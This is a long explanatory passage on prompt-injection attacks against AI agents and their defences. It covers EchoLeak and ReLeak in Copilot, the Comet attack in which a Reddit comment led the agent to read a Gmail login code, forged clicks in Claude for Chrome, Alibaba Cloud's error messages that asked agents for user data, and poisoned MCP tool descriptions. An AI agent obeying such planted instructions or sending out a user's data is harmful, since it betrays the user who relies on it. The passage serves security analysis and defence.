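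Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report. Because Microsoft hosts Copilot, customers had nothing to install, but they also couldn't have protected themselves earlier. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes strip embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content, and reportedly let organisations restrict Copilot's use of external messages.

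The Hacker News reported no evidence that EchoLeak had been used maliciously and said Microsoft's advisory required no customer action (*Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, 2025). According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

The lack of customer complaints would not have been much evidence by itself, because the leak would have looked like a broken image to a victim, as Reddy and Gujral note. Microsoft was in a better position to check, because the final request passed through its own Teams service, which could have recorded it.

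### The lethal trifecta

Five days after the disclosure, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out a simple test for this kind of risk. The lethal trifecta is his name for three abilities combined in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data to the attacker

In EchoLeak, Copilot could read internal files, it read email from strangers, and its answers could make the browser contact an outside server. An agent with all three of these properties can be induced to steal the data. According to the test, removing any one of them would have prevented the theft, and EchoLeak is a good case for checking this.

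If Copilot had been able to read incoming mail from strangers but none of the user's internal messages or files, the email could still have steered the answer and made the browser contact the attacker's server, but there would have been far less to steal. Some private data would remain, because the context window also contains the user's questions, and an employee might ask about a planned redundancy. An assistant without access to work documents would also be nearly useless for office work.

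If Copilot had kept its access to internal files but ignored mail from outside, it would not have read the malicious email. Reddy and Gujral conclude that EchoLeak would then fail "by design". The attacker could still try ordinary phishing on the recipient, take over a colleague's account, or send a document that an employee saves to a shared folder, where it would look like internal material. The organisation therefore has to track who wrote a document as well as where it is stored.

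Ignoring outside mail would make Copilot less useful, because the answer to a question about a customer often depends on what the customer wrote. As a compromise, Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot use internal sources by default and outside ones only when the user explicitly asks. Each answer would draw on sources from only one level of trust, so a request to summarise a supplier's email would not also bring in the internal budget.

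Finally, if Copilot had read the same material but had no way to send anything out, the model might still have obeyed the email and gathered the sensitive information, but only the employee would have seen it. The attacker could still have corrupted the answer or persuaded the employee to send him the information. Willison counts even a link for the user to click as external communication, so removing Copilot's ability to send data out means dealing with links as well as automatic requests.

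This last restriction probably reduces an office assistant's usefulness the least, since a summary of someone's work rarely needs an image from an unknown server. Reddy and Gujral compared possible defences in a table and also concluded that strict limits on outgoing requests would stop the zero-click leak, but that labelling untrusted text would not. They based the comparison on reasoning and ran no experiments.

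The test therefore works well on EchoLeak, provided that the ability in question is completely removed. But it only covers data theft, which was the main danger here because Copilot could not send email on its own. An agent with wider powers can do harm without leaking anything, like the one that sent a resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration.

Willison also quotes a broader rule from a paper on design patterns for agents. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". The later Rule of Two similarly treats changes to data or systems the same way as external communication. The paper's broader rule is safer but harder to apply, because someone has to decide which actions are consequential.

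### Copilot and Grok in 2026

EchoLeak could have been a one-off mistake in a new product. Disclosures over the following 18 months make that hard to believe:

| Disclosed | Attack and product | What the user had to do | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Click a link to a genuine Microsoft address | Emails, calendar details and indexed files |
| August 2026 | ChatMate, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask about a malicious document | Microsoft 365 data |
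| August 2026 | CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | Click a malicious link | Data from connected mail, file storage and calendars |
| August 2026 | An attack on xAI's Grok | Ask for a summary of a malicious web page | Name, approximate location, subscription tier and current chat |
| December 2026 | ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask an ordinary work question | Confidential work data |

SearchLeak came a year after EchoLeak. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported that the security company Varonis had chained three bugs to extract the data. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although its numerical score was only 6.5. Microsoft's official advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), has the same title as its EchoLeak advisory. The title is generic, so the match shows that the outcome recurred but not that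 the cause was the same.

Three more disclosures followed in August. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) described a malicious document that gave an outsider continuing control of a user's Copilot session. The attacker could explore the victim's data by sending prompts, reading the responses and deciding what to ask next, whereas EchoLeak's attacker had to write the instructions in advance.

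Varonis also discovered CoSnitch, which affected the consumer version of Copilot. The United Nations University described it as a one-click attack that silently extracted data from connected applications such as Gmail and Google Drive, with a CVSS score of 8.8. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that the attack also poisoned Copilot's persistent memory, and that Microsoft had patched the vulnerability on its servers.

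The Grok case involved a different company. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) reported the attack in late August. Filters missed the malicious instructions. *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 60%, but even 20% is worrying for an attack that is so easy to repeat.

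The August attacks all needed more from the user than EchoLeak did, either a click, a question about a particular document, or a request to summarise a particular page. They are good evidence that assistants still followed strangers' instructions and could still send data out, but not that an unopened email was still enough to leak data.

On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, found by the team behind EchoLeak, which was by then part of Cato Networks. Each attack began with an email that the victim never had to open. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's injection defences failed to block any of the three, and quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made".

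### What a patch fixes

A defender of these products could reply that the disclosure process is working. Researchers found EchoLeak and ReLeak, reported them privately and waited for Microsoft to fix them before publishing. Neither is known to have been used maliciously. Software has always had vulnerabilities, and few people conclude that businesses should stop using it.

That reply is partly persuasive, particularly for hosted services, where one fix protects every customer. But it relies on honest researchers finding each flaw before attackers do and on the vendor then acting quickly. Adversa AI told xAI about the Grok attack on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August, eleven weeks later. The AI Downside found that xAI had issued neither a patch nor a public advisory by late August.

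Microsoft has also been slow at times. Antipov (2026) reported in *Минус половина бюджета за клик. Встречайте новый метод автоматического взома через Copilot*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that Microsoft had not completely fixed one Copilot flaw 144 days after being notified. The ReLeak fixes took between four weeks and about three and a half months. An attacker who had found the same flaws independently could have used them during that time.

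Willison observes that vendors almost always respond to these attacks by closing the route the data took out. This is worthwhile, and in one respect better than improving a filter, because no rewording of the email can reopen a properly closed route. However, the model can still treat a stranger's text as instructions, and it still has the private data, so the attacker only needs to find another route out.

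ReLeak provided three, as Faisal describes:

- An image address carried the data, and Microsoft's Bing service fetched it from the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background processing later accessed that link.
- Copilot's code-running tool, which was supposed to have no network access, sent the data directly.

The Bing route closely resembles EchoLeak's. In both, an image request reached the attacker through a Microsoft service, and Bing's domain was already on the approved list that Ravia published in 2025. Closing the Teams route had left a similar one open. The other two routes used features that an administrator would probably not think of as ways to contact outsiders, such as Copilot's ability to save a spreadsheet.

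This makes external communication the easiest part of the trifecta to remove in principle, though removing it is hard in practice. Blocking known routes one at a time requires a complete list of everything the product can do, which changes with every new feature. Blocking all outgoing requests by default and allowing a few specific ones is more robust, but EchoLeak got through such an allowlist because one of its entries was too broad.

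Vendors can repair products they control from end to end. But if a customer connects one company's mailbox tool to another's web tool, the combination can have all three parts of the trifecta even when each tool works as designed. Willison warns that the vendors can do nothing to protect the user in that case.

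## Browser agents inside logged-in accounts

A browser agent loads pages, clicks, types and submits forms in the user's own browser. The user is usually logged in to email, a bank, work tools and social media, so the agent can reach these accounts from the start. It also reads pages that strangers wrote, and it can post and send things. People have long opened dubious websites in the same browser as their bank, and this has been fairly safe because the browser keeps the sites separate.

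### The same-origin policy

When a user logs in to a website, the site sends the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests to identify the user. Suppose a script on a recipe page tries to fetch the user's webmail. If the browser attached the cookie and let the script read the reply, the recipe site could read the inbox.

The same-origin policy prevents this. An origin is the protocol, host name and port in a web address, so the recipe site and the webmail site have different origins. A script in a page from one origin cannot read data from another unless the second site explicitly allows it. The recipe page may still be able to send a request to the webmail site, but the browser blocks it from reading the response.

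The policy restricts scripts but not the user. A person can read a recipe in one tab, switch to webmail and type in whatever the recipe suggested. Browsers permit this because the person decides what to copy from one site to the other.

A browser agent reads a page in one tab, which puts the text in its context window, and then clicks and types in another tab. Each step looks like ordinary activity by the logged-in user. No script crosses from one origin to another, so the browser has nothing to block. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, call the same-origin policy "effectively useless" once an agent follows instructions from a web page.

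The policy still stops the attacker's own scripts from reading the mailbox, but the attacker doesn't need a script if he can get the agent to read the mailbox for him.

### Comet and the Reddit comment

Chaikin and Kaul Sahib work for Brave, a browser company that was developing its own agent when they examined Comet, the AI browser from the search company Perplexity. Brave therefore had a commercial interest in finding fault with Comet, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw within two days of their report in July 2025.

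In their demonstration, a user opened a Reddit thread and clicked a button to summarise the page. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. Without any further action from the user, the agent looked up his email address on his Perplexity account page and requested a one-time login code. It opened Gmail, where he was already logged in, and read the code. It then posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could collect them and take over the Perplexity account.

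The attacker controlled none of the sites involved and only needed to be able to post a comment. The stolen data also left through Reddit, a site the user had chosen to visit. Strict limits on contacting unknown servers would have stopped EchoLeak but not this leak. A check on outgoing links of the kind OpenAI uses would also have missed it. In a logged-in browser, data could leak through any site where the user can post.

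The demonstration exposed one account, but according to Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, the agent had the user's full privileges in every logged-in session, which could include banking, company systems and cloud storage.

Perplexity released its first fix on 27 July, but Brave tested it the next day and found it incomplete. By 13 August the attack seemed to fail, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still had not fully mitigated attacks of this kind. PPC Land reported that Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed". That could be true if the company meant only the attack that Brave had demonstrated.

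In October 2025, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* described another way to attack Comet, through screenshots containing text that people could not see, and a related flaw in the Fellou browser. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reported that Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Microsoft Edge, Gemini in Chrome and Claude in Chrome at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. The attacks could steal information and take over accounts without a click. Callahan writes in Forkast that some of the vendors declined to patch.

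### Claude for Chrome and the forged click

Claude in Chrome, formerly called Claude for Chrome, is a browser extension that lets Claude operate the user's tabs. Many people run several extensions, some of which have permission to read and change pages on particular sites. The same-origin policy does not restrict an extension on the sites where it has that permission.

In late April 2026 the security company LayerX found a flaw in Claude for Chrome that it named ClaudeBleed. The extension accepted commands from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, without checking which script on the page had issued them, so another extension could give Claude commands. The demonstrations LayerX lists include stealing source code from a private repository, and emailing a summary of the user's last five messages to an outsider and then deleting the sent copy.

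Anthropic's first fix, in May, was incomplete. It restricted outside callers to nine tasks built into the extension, so a rogue extension could no longer write its own instructions for Claude. Three of the tasks were practice for new users, three involved DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc (with its comments) and calendar.

Any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could still start the nine tasks. Claude for Chrome launched a task when someone clicked a particular button on the site. Browsers label each click as coming from a person or a script, but Manifold Security discovered that Claude for Chrome never checked the label. A script could therefore fake the click, according to The Hacker News (2026), which examined the extension's code and confirmed the flaw.

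By default, Claude asked the user to approve the task before it read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran immediately, and the rating rose to 9.6. Manifold demonstrated the false trigger but did not show an attacker obtaining a victim's mail. TechRadar reported that the built-in tasks could also modify sales leads in Salesforce.

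Manifold also found that the extension's side panel read its permission mode from its own URL, and that one value turned off every approval. Only the extension could set that value, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to exploit it. Anthropic closed the report as informative, arguing that the extension used the value only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. That is reasonable for the current code, but keeping this design makes any later mistake more harmful.

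Anthropic's handling of the forged click is harder to defend. Manifold reported it on 21 May. Anthropic replied the next day and closed the report as a duplicate of ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It marked the ClaudeBleed report as resolved before 9 June. But the relevant code had not changed by 7 July, eight releases after the version Manifold first examined. The Hacker News found no patch or public advisory as of 14 July.

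In August the extension left its trial phase. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes new defences against prompt injection but does not mention the forged click. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported that other researchers, at Forever Security, had also used a separate extension to control the agents in Claude in Chrome, Comet, Edge and Opera Neon. On Comet they could also read files on the user's computer.

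The risk can extend beyond the browser. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman showed in November that an extension with control of claude.ai could make Anthropic's desktop agent run code, even on a different computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, the feature that allowed this, but Weizman argues that other Claude products share its design.

### Why the two failures need different repairs

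In the Comet attack, the model treated a stranger's comment as an instruction. Better training can make this mistake rarer but can't rule it out.

The forged click worked without any mistake by the model. Claude received a request that Anthropic had written, through the channel that carried the user's genuine requests, and nothing in the text was suspicious. Even a perfect model would have read the mail, because as far as it could tell, the user had asked it to. Manifold reproduced the flaw with the panel set to Opus, Sonnet or Fable, three of Anthropic's models.

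Filtering what the model reads would be equally ineffective. Ax Sharma, Manifold's head of research, told CyberScoop that ClaudeBleed showed why monitoring agents at the prompt layer is "fundamentally insufficient". His point applies even more strongly to the later flaw, in which every prompt was Anthropic's own.

The flaw should be fixed in ordinary software. Manifold proposed a single line of code that rejects any click generated by a script. That would reliably close this route, but a rogue extension might find another way to issue the command. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) observed that the list of nine tasks changed which requests could be made but didn't restrict who could make them. A lasting fix has to authenticate the sender of every command, however it arrives.

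Other vendors have fixed similar vulnerabilities. Google fixed one in Gemini in Chrome in January 2026, before the details became public, and Microsoft fixed a less severe one in Edge in July.

A malicious extension with access to every site could read Gmail without Claude's help, but one with permission only on claude.ai should have no access to Gmail. Claude for Chrome gave it that access, which is why LayerX called ClaudeBleed a confused deputy. Forever Security's extension needed two common permissions, including the ability to change web pages, which ad blockers use.

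Even so, the attacker first has to get his extension into the victim's browser, whereas the Comet attacker only had to leave a comment on a page the victim might ask Comet to summarize.

### Injection attempts on the open web

Researchers planted the text in all of these demonstrations. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measured how often such text already appears on public web pages. The researchers searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public web archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 telltale phrases. They reviewed the matches, since many came from articles about prompt injection, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000.

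Two search engines for internet-connected servers supplied another 3,300 or so, for a total of 15,387. The researchers sorted these by apparent purpose, and some had more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are bots | 3,096 |
| Override the task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
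| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 attempts at theft targeted only the system's standing instructions. Most of the injected text came from website owners who apparently wanted to keep AI crawlers away or waste their time. In the Common Crawl sample, owners had placed about 81% of the injections. Visitors had posted only 220, in places like comments and forums, the channel the Comet attacker used.

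The widely repeated figure of a 32% rise comes from Google's own study of Common Crawl, published in April 2026. Google searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the results and then checked them by hand. It found pranks, attempts to influence search rankings, requests to stay away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

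Google did not publish the counts behind that percentage, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The study describes the malicious examples as unsophisticated, and many seemed to be experiments by individual site owners. Google still expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and cheaper for criminals to attack.

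Some attacks show signs of organisation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that the security company Forcepoint had found the same templates on multiple domains, which suggested shared tools. In July 2026, Proofpoint researchers described a market for such tools. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were developing, refining and advertising them. eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that subscriptions started at about $150 a month. The advertisements show that sellers expect buyers, but criminals' claims about their own products are weak evidence that the tools work.

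None of these figures measures successful attacks. For hostile text to cause harm, an agent has to load the page, the model has to follow the text, and the agent needs access worth abusing. Khodayari and colleagues tested only whether models follow the text. They took 100 of the injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%), including 5 of the 800 trials with closed commercial models. Because the models had no tools or accounts, a successful injection usually led to something like a summary in the wrong style.

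Models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received a page as plain text, but 1.1% when they received its HTML, which shows when a passage is hidden from human readers. An agent that converts a page to plain text loses that clue. However, HTML pages are long, and about a fifth of the HTML trials ended in an error, mostly because the page did not fit in the model's context window. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and complied with it anyway.

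These low rates come from crude text that was rarely written for a particular agent, so they are weak evidence of how an adaptive attacker would fare. The prevalence figures may also be too low. Khodayari and colleagues could miss unfamiliar wording and other languages, and a site can show hostile text to agents while sending the crawler a clean page. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, including email, where a browser agent with the user's accounts spends much of its time. The evidence suggests that attempts at data theft were rare on public pages in early 2026, but nobody has a good count of attempts inside logged-in accounts, where they would do the most damage.

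### Browser permissions and what they cost

Brave's researchers recommended separating agent browsing from ordinary browsing and requiring the user's approval for sensitive actions. Kaul Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, writes that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. Browser agents now commonly offer some version of three protections:

| Protection | Effect on the Comet attack | Effect on the forged click | Cost to the user |
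|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | The agent could not have opened the user's Gmail or account page | The tasks would have had no private accounts to read | The agent cannot do anything that requires an account |
| Site permissions | Blocks the attack if Gmail is off limits | Blocks the mail task if Gmail is off limits | The user has to choose sites in advance, and tasks stop at the edge of the list |
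| Confirmation | The user could have refused the Gmail visit or the Reddit reply | The user could have refused a task he never requested | Frequent interruptions, and the agent cannot work unattended |

Logged-out mode, which OpenAI offers in Atlas, is the strongest of these for everyday research. A malicious page can still distort a summary, but it cannot send the agent into the user's mailbox. But many people want a browser agent because it can use their accounts. Anthropic promotes its extension as a way to reach internal dashboards and supplier portals through "existing logins".

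Anthropic describes permissions as the first line of defence. Users can grant or revoke Claude's access to individual sites, and company administrators can limit it to approved domains. This restores some of the separation that the same-origin policy used to provide, but a list of approved sites is less precise. If a user approves Reddit for one task and Gmail for another, the agent keeps access to both, and a Reddit comment could again lead it to the mailbox. Permissions that expire with each task would prevent this, but the user would have to grant access more often. Approving a site also does not verify who wrote the text on it, and even a trustworthy site such as Gmail contains many messages from strangers.

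Confirmation works only if the user notices that something is wrong. In the Comet case, a request to open Gmail during a Reddit summary would have looked odd. The forged click is harder to notice, because the approval box belongs to the real Claude and describes a plausible task. Malwarebytes warned that a victim might see only a normal-looking interaction or a brief permission prompt. Someone who approves dozens of these prompts a day could easily approve one triggered by an attacker.

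Since August, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome has by default approved actions that a separate classifier model considers safe and consistent with the user's request, instead of asking the user each time. Users can switch back to manual approval. Anthropic reports that almost no attacks got past its combined safeguards in its latest tests, and users may consider approval requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. But comparing an action with the user's request helps only if the request came from the user, so this check depends on the extension authenticating the commands it receives.

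When Anthropic first announced the extension, Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, repeated his expectation that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed". The safeguards have improved since then, but the demonstrations of 2026 show that his concern is still reasonable. Users who want an agent in their browser anyway can give it a separate browser profile, with no other extensions and only the logins that the task needs. They will have to sign in again and switch between windows, but a hostile page could reach fewer accounts, and no other extension could forge a click.

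## Alibaba Cloud's tool and instructions from a trusted supplier

Claude for Chrome acted on the forged click because it didn't check who had sent the command. Programs that communicate over the internet usually do check. When a company's software connects to its cloud provider, it verifies the provider's certificate, a file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key, and stops if the certificate is wrong. Developers tend to trust whatever comes back over such a connection. This has been fairly safe with ordinary software, which reads an error code and ignores any prose around it, but an AI agent also reads the prose.

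In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud acknowledged that its official command-line tool had returned error responses that included requests for AI agents to provide details of the user's computer and the agents' own instructions.

### What the developer saw

A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX was using an agent to look up storage, virtual machines, databases and bills through version 3.3.4 of the tool. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), calls to several services began to fail after about an hour of normal use. Some of them returned 7,153 bytes of English text in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. The text was written for the agent and told it to send back five kinds of information:

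| Subject | Information requested |
|---|---|
| User | Login name, and the email address attached to the user's code changes |
| Computer | Public IP address and, for a cloud machine, its provider, region and instance |
| Agent | Name and model, read from environment variables and configuration files |
| Project | Address of the code repository |
| Task | The agent's goal, standing instructions, limits and available tools |

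*Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the text threatened agents with rejection if they didn't comply and offered them a way to unlock further requests if they did. The reply address was on Alibaba's domain.

The list contained no passwords, but it would have identified a person and the project he was working on, and an agent's standing instructions can contain anything the operator wrote there. Environment variables often hold secret keys, so an agent that printed all of them to find the model's name would have put those keys in its context window. ZengLeiPro pointed out that his cloud queries needed none of this information. He supplied none of it and never contacted the reply address.

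### Tracing the response to the service

A tampered copy of the tool could have produced the strange text, as could someone intercepting the connection. ZengLeiPro tested both explanations.

He first repeated the requests with a separate program he had written to check the server's certificate. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and his Mac had no extra root certificate that would have let an interceptor impersonate the company. He then tried curl, a general-purpose program for making web requests. 网易's *阿里云被曝CLI钓鱼提示词注入？* (2026), on the Chinese portal NetEase, reports that the text came back whenever the request carried the official tool's exact User-Agent, a line giving a program's name and version. When he changed the version number or the processor type in that line, the service responded normally.

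Other programs received the same text, so the tool on ZengLeiPro's computer was not producing it. The certificate made interception very unlikely, and he concluded that the text came from the server holding Alibaba's certificate or a gateway behind it. All the tests ran on his machine, and one other forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. That user may have tried after the responses stopped, or the service may have sent them only to particular accounts or addresses. The company soon confirmed that the responses were its own.

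### Alibaba Cloud's explanation

On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud's customer service said on the social network Weibo that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse policy, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment the task was running in. The company said the prompt was meant to help it study suspicious automation and recognise malicious attacks more accurately, and that it would use the information only for security.

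It promised that it would take such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and that "countermeasure information will no longer be returned ..." (The Hacker News' translation). Cornelißen found neither a security advisory nor confirmation that the changes were in place.

The explanation that a high rate of requests was the trigger doesn't fit the tests well. ZengLeiPro got the text from single requests and, according to Cornelißen, even from requests without an access key. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have had a lasting effect on his setup.

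Nobody outside Alibaba Cloud knows how many customers received the policy text or for how long. No agent is known to have complied, and the company has not said whether it received any data. As with EchoLeak, the lack of complaints is weak evidence that no data leaked.

About 40 minutes before ZengLeiPro's queries began to fail, James Kettle of the security company PortSwigger published the same text, with the same error code. The text came from a target in a private bug bounty programme, through which a company pays outsiders to find its flaws, and was aimed at his AI testing tool. Nobody has confirmed a connection between the two incidents. Kettle didn't name the target, so it could have been another part of Alibaba or a different company using the same countermeasure.

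### Authentication and authority

The certificate correctly showed that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's systems. This authenticated the sender but did not establish its authority, meaning which actions it was entitled to have carried out. Similarly, a genuine letter from an electricity company can tell a customer how much he owes, but it doesn't entitle the company to read his diary.

Alibaba Cloud has authority over its own service, so it can refuse a request, slow it down or close an account. That authority doesn't extend to files on a customer's laptop or to the instructions the customer gave his agent. Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes the same distinction by excluding tool results from the parties whose instructions carry weight.

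An agent can't simply ignore everything a supplier writes, because error messages often explain how to make the next request work. Some hypothetical messages show where the supplier's authority ends:

| Message from a cloud provider | Who can decide | Sensible response from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests, try again in a minute | The provider | Wait |
| This request must name a region | The provider sets the rule, and the user's task determines the region | Add the region, or ask if the task doesn't settle it |
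| Install the latest version of our tool | The user | Ask first |
| Send us your instructions and the user's email address | The user | Refuse and report the request |

The first two messages concern only the provider's service and the user's task. The others would have the agent change the user's computer or disclose information that the task doesn't require, so the agent needs the user's permission to follow them, no matter who sends them.

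Cornelißen argues for a similar rule, under which an agent reads files and contacts outside servers only when the user's task requires it, never because of instructions in a tool's output. He wants the harness to enforce this, because labels alone are unreliable. ARTEX, a framework for security testing with AI agents, marked tool output as untrusted, and its model still ran an injected command. Restricting the network would not have been enough in the Alibaba Cloud case either, because a company that uses Alibaba Cloud has to let its agent contact Alibaba's domain, and the reply address was on that domain.

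### The supplier's case

Alibaba Cloud has good reason to defend itself against automated abuse, since any service that programs can call will attract some, and agents make it easier to carry out. *消息称阿里全面禁用Claude，禁令于7月10日正式生效* (李, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to the US Senate Banking Committee in June and accused Alibaba itself of using about 25,000 fake accounts to hold more than 28 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks. Anthropic called this an industrial-scale distillation attack, in which Alibaba allegedly collected Claude's answers to train its own models. A provider that suspects similar abuse would want to know which agent is calling, what it has been told to do and who runs it.

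However, a prompt hidden in an error message is a poor way to identify abusers. An abuser can lie in reply and, if ZengLeiPro's tests are right, could also have avoided the prompt by changing the version number in the User-Agent, which an honest customer running the official tool had no reason to do. The prompt might still have caught careless abusers whose agents obeyed it, but an honest customer's agent could also have obeyed it and disclosed the customer's data without consent.

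The provider could have slowed or blocked the requests, contacted the account holder, or published a standard way for agents to identify themselves. These options would have been better because they don't depend on agents obeying instructions in error messages, which criminals could write just as easily. Alibaba Cloud evidently knows the danger. Its *Qoder integration guide* warns customers who use its coding agents about prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data, and says that models have difficulty defending against them on their own.

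Anthropic has also gathered information about its users covertly. According to 李, versions of Claude Code from April 2026 onwards read the computer's time zone and checked whether the user's connection settings mentioned Chinese cloud or AI companies. The software then recorded the result by swapping punctuation marks in the system prompt. *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this an experiment. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code from 10 July and classed it as high-risk software. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) also covers the ban. Five months later, Alibaba Cloud was asking customers' agents for considerably more information.

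Anthropic's markers were part of ordinary program code, so they worked regardless of what the model did. Alibaba Cloud's request worked only if the agent followed it, so a cautious model or an approval prompt could have stopped it. Neither company told customers in advance, and both cases give a company reason to check what a trusted supplier's software sends and requests.

Few suppliers seem to go as far as Alibaba Cloud did. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports on a scan by the security company Signals Corps of the headers in 217 million web responses. Headers are lines of technical information that accompany a web page, and people rarely see them. The scan found 7,959 sites with headers addressed to AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. It would have missed a countermeasure like Alibaba Cloud's, though, because a web crawler doesn't make the kind of request that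 ZengLeiPro's tool made.

### Tool descriptions and the Model Context Protocol

Alibaba Cloud's text arrived in reply to a request, but with many newer tools, the supplier's text reaches the model before the agent has requested anything.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Previously, developers had to write a separate connector for each service they wanted an agent to use, such as a calendar or a database. With MCP, the supplier of each service provides a program called an MCP server, and any compatible application can connect to it.

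In outline, the application connects to a server and requests a list of the server's tools. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it accepts. The harness puts the list in the context window, alongside the tools from every other connected server, and then sends each tool call to the right server.

The model needs the tool descriptions to choose well, but an outside supplier wrote them, and the model reads all of them whichever tool it uses. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed how a malicious supplier could exploit this. In one test, it gave the coding application Cursor a tool that appeared only to add two numbers. The tool's description told the agent to read private files on the user's computer, including a key used to log in to other machines, and to pass their contents to the tool as an extra input, which Cursor did.

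In another test, the user had connected a trusted server, which provided a tool for sending email, and a malicious one. The description of the malicious server's tool contained false rules about the email tool. The agent followed them and sent the user's messages to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not require the agent to call the malicious tool. The email server had no fault, so inspecting it would not have revealed the problem.

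The user had approved these tools, but the approval didn't help, for several reasons:

- Cursor showed the user a simplified summary of the tool and its inputs, while the model read the full description.
- The user approved each server separately, and the harm came from the effect of one server's text on another server's tool.
- A server can change its descriptions after the user has approved them.

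Invariant Labs demonstrated the last problem a few days later with a server that first offered a harmless tool, then changed the tool's description on a later launch. The new description made the agent use a separate, trusted WhatsApp connection to send the user's message history to the attacker. WhatsApp's encryption protects messages from outsiders on the network, but here an authorised program read and forwarded them.

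The researchers recommended that applications show users the whole description and clearly mark the parts that only the model would otherwise see. They also recommended pinning each approved version by storing a digital fingerprint of it, so that any change requires new approval, and limiting how data passes between servers. Pinning is the most reliable measure because software can enforce it exactly. However, it doesn't protect against a description that was malicious when the user first approved it, and few users would read a long technical description closely enough to notice the problem.

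All of these demonstrations required the user to install a malicious server. That is a real obstacle, but a server can also turn malicious after people already rely on it. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that an unofficial MCP server for Postmark, an email delivery service, had behaved normally through 15 versions before the next one began copying every outgoing email to an outside address. The change was in the server's code and involved no prompt injection, so the emails would have leaked even with a pinned tool description and a model that resists every prompt injection. Developers who pin descriptions should therefore also pin the version of the server's code.

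Under the MCP specification, applications should treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. This is sensible for unknown suppliers, but the exception assumes that a trusted supplier will only send text that is safe to follow. Alibaba Cloud's customers had good reason to trust the company.

### Coding agents and text from other contributors

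An honest supplier can still deliver an attacker's text. A coding agent reads project files, bug reports, comments and proposed changes, which the service hosting the project passes on unchanged. The service authenticates itself to the agent, but others wrote most of what it sends.

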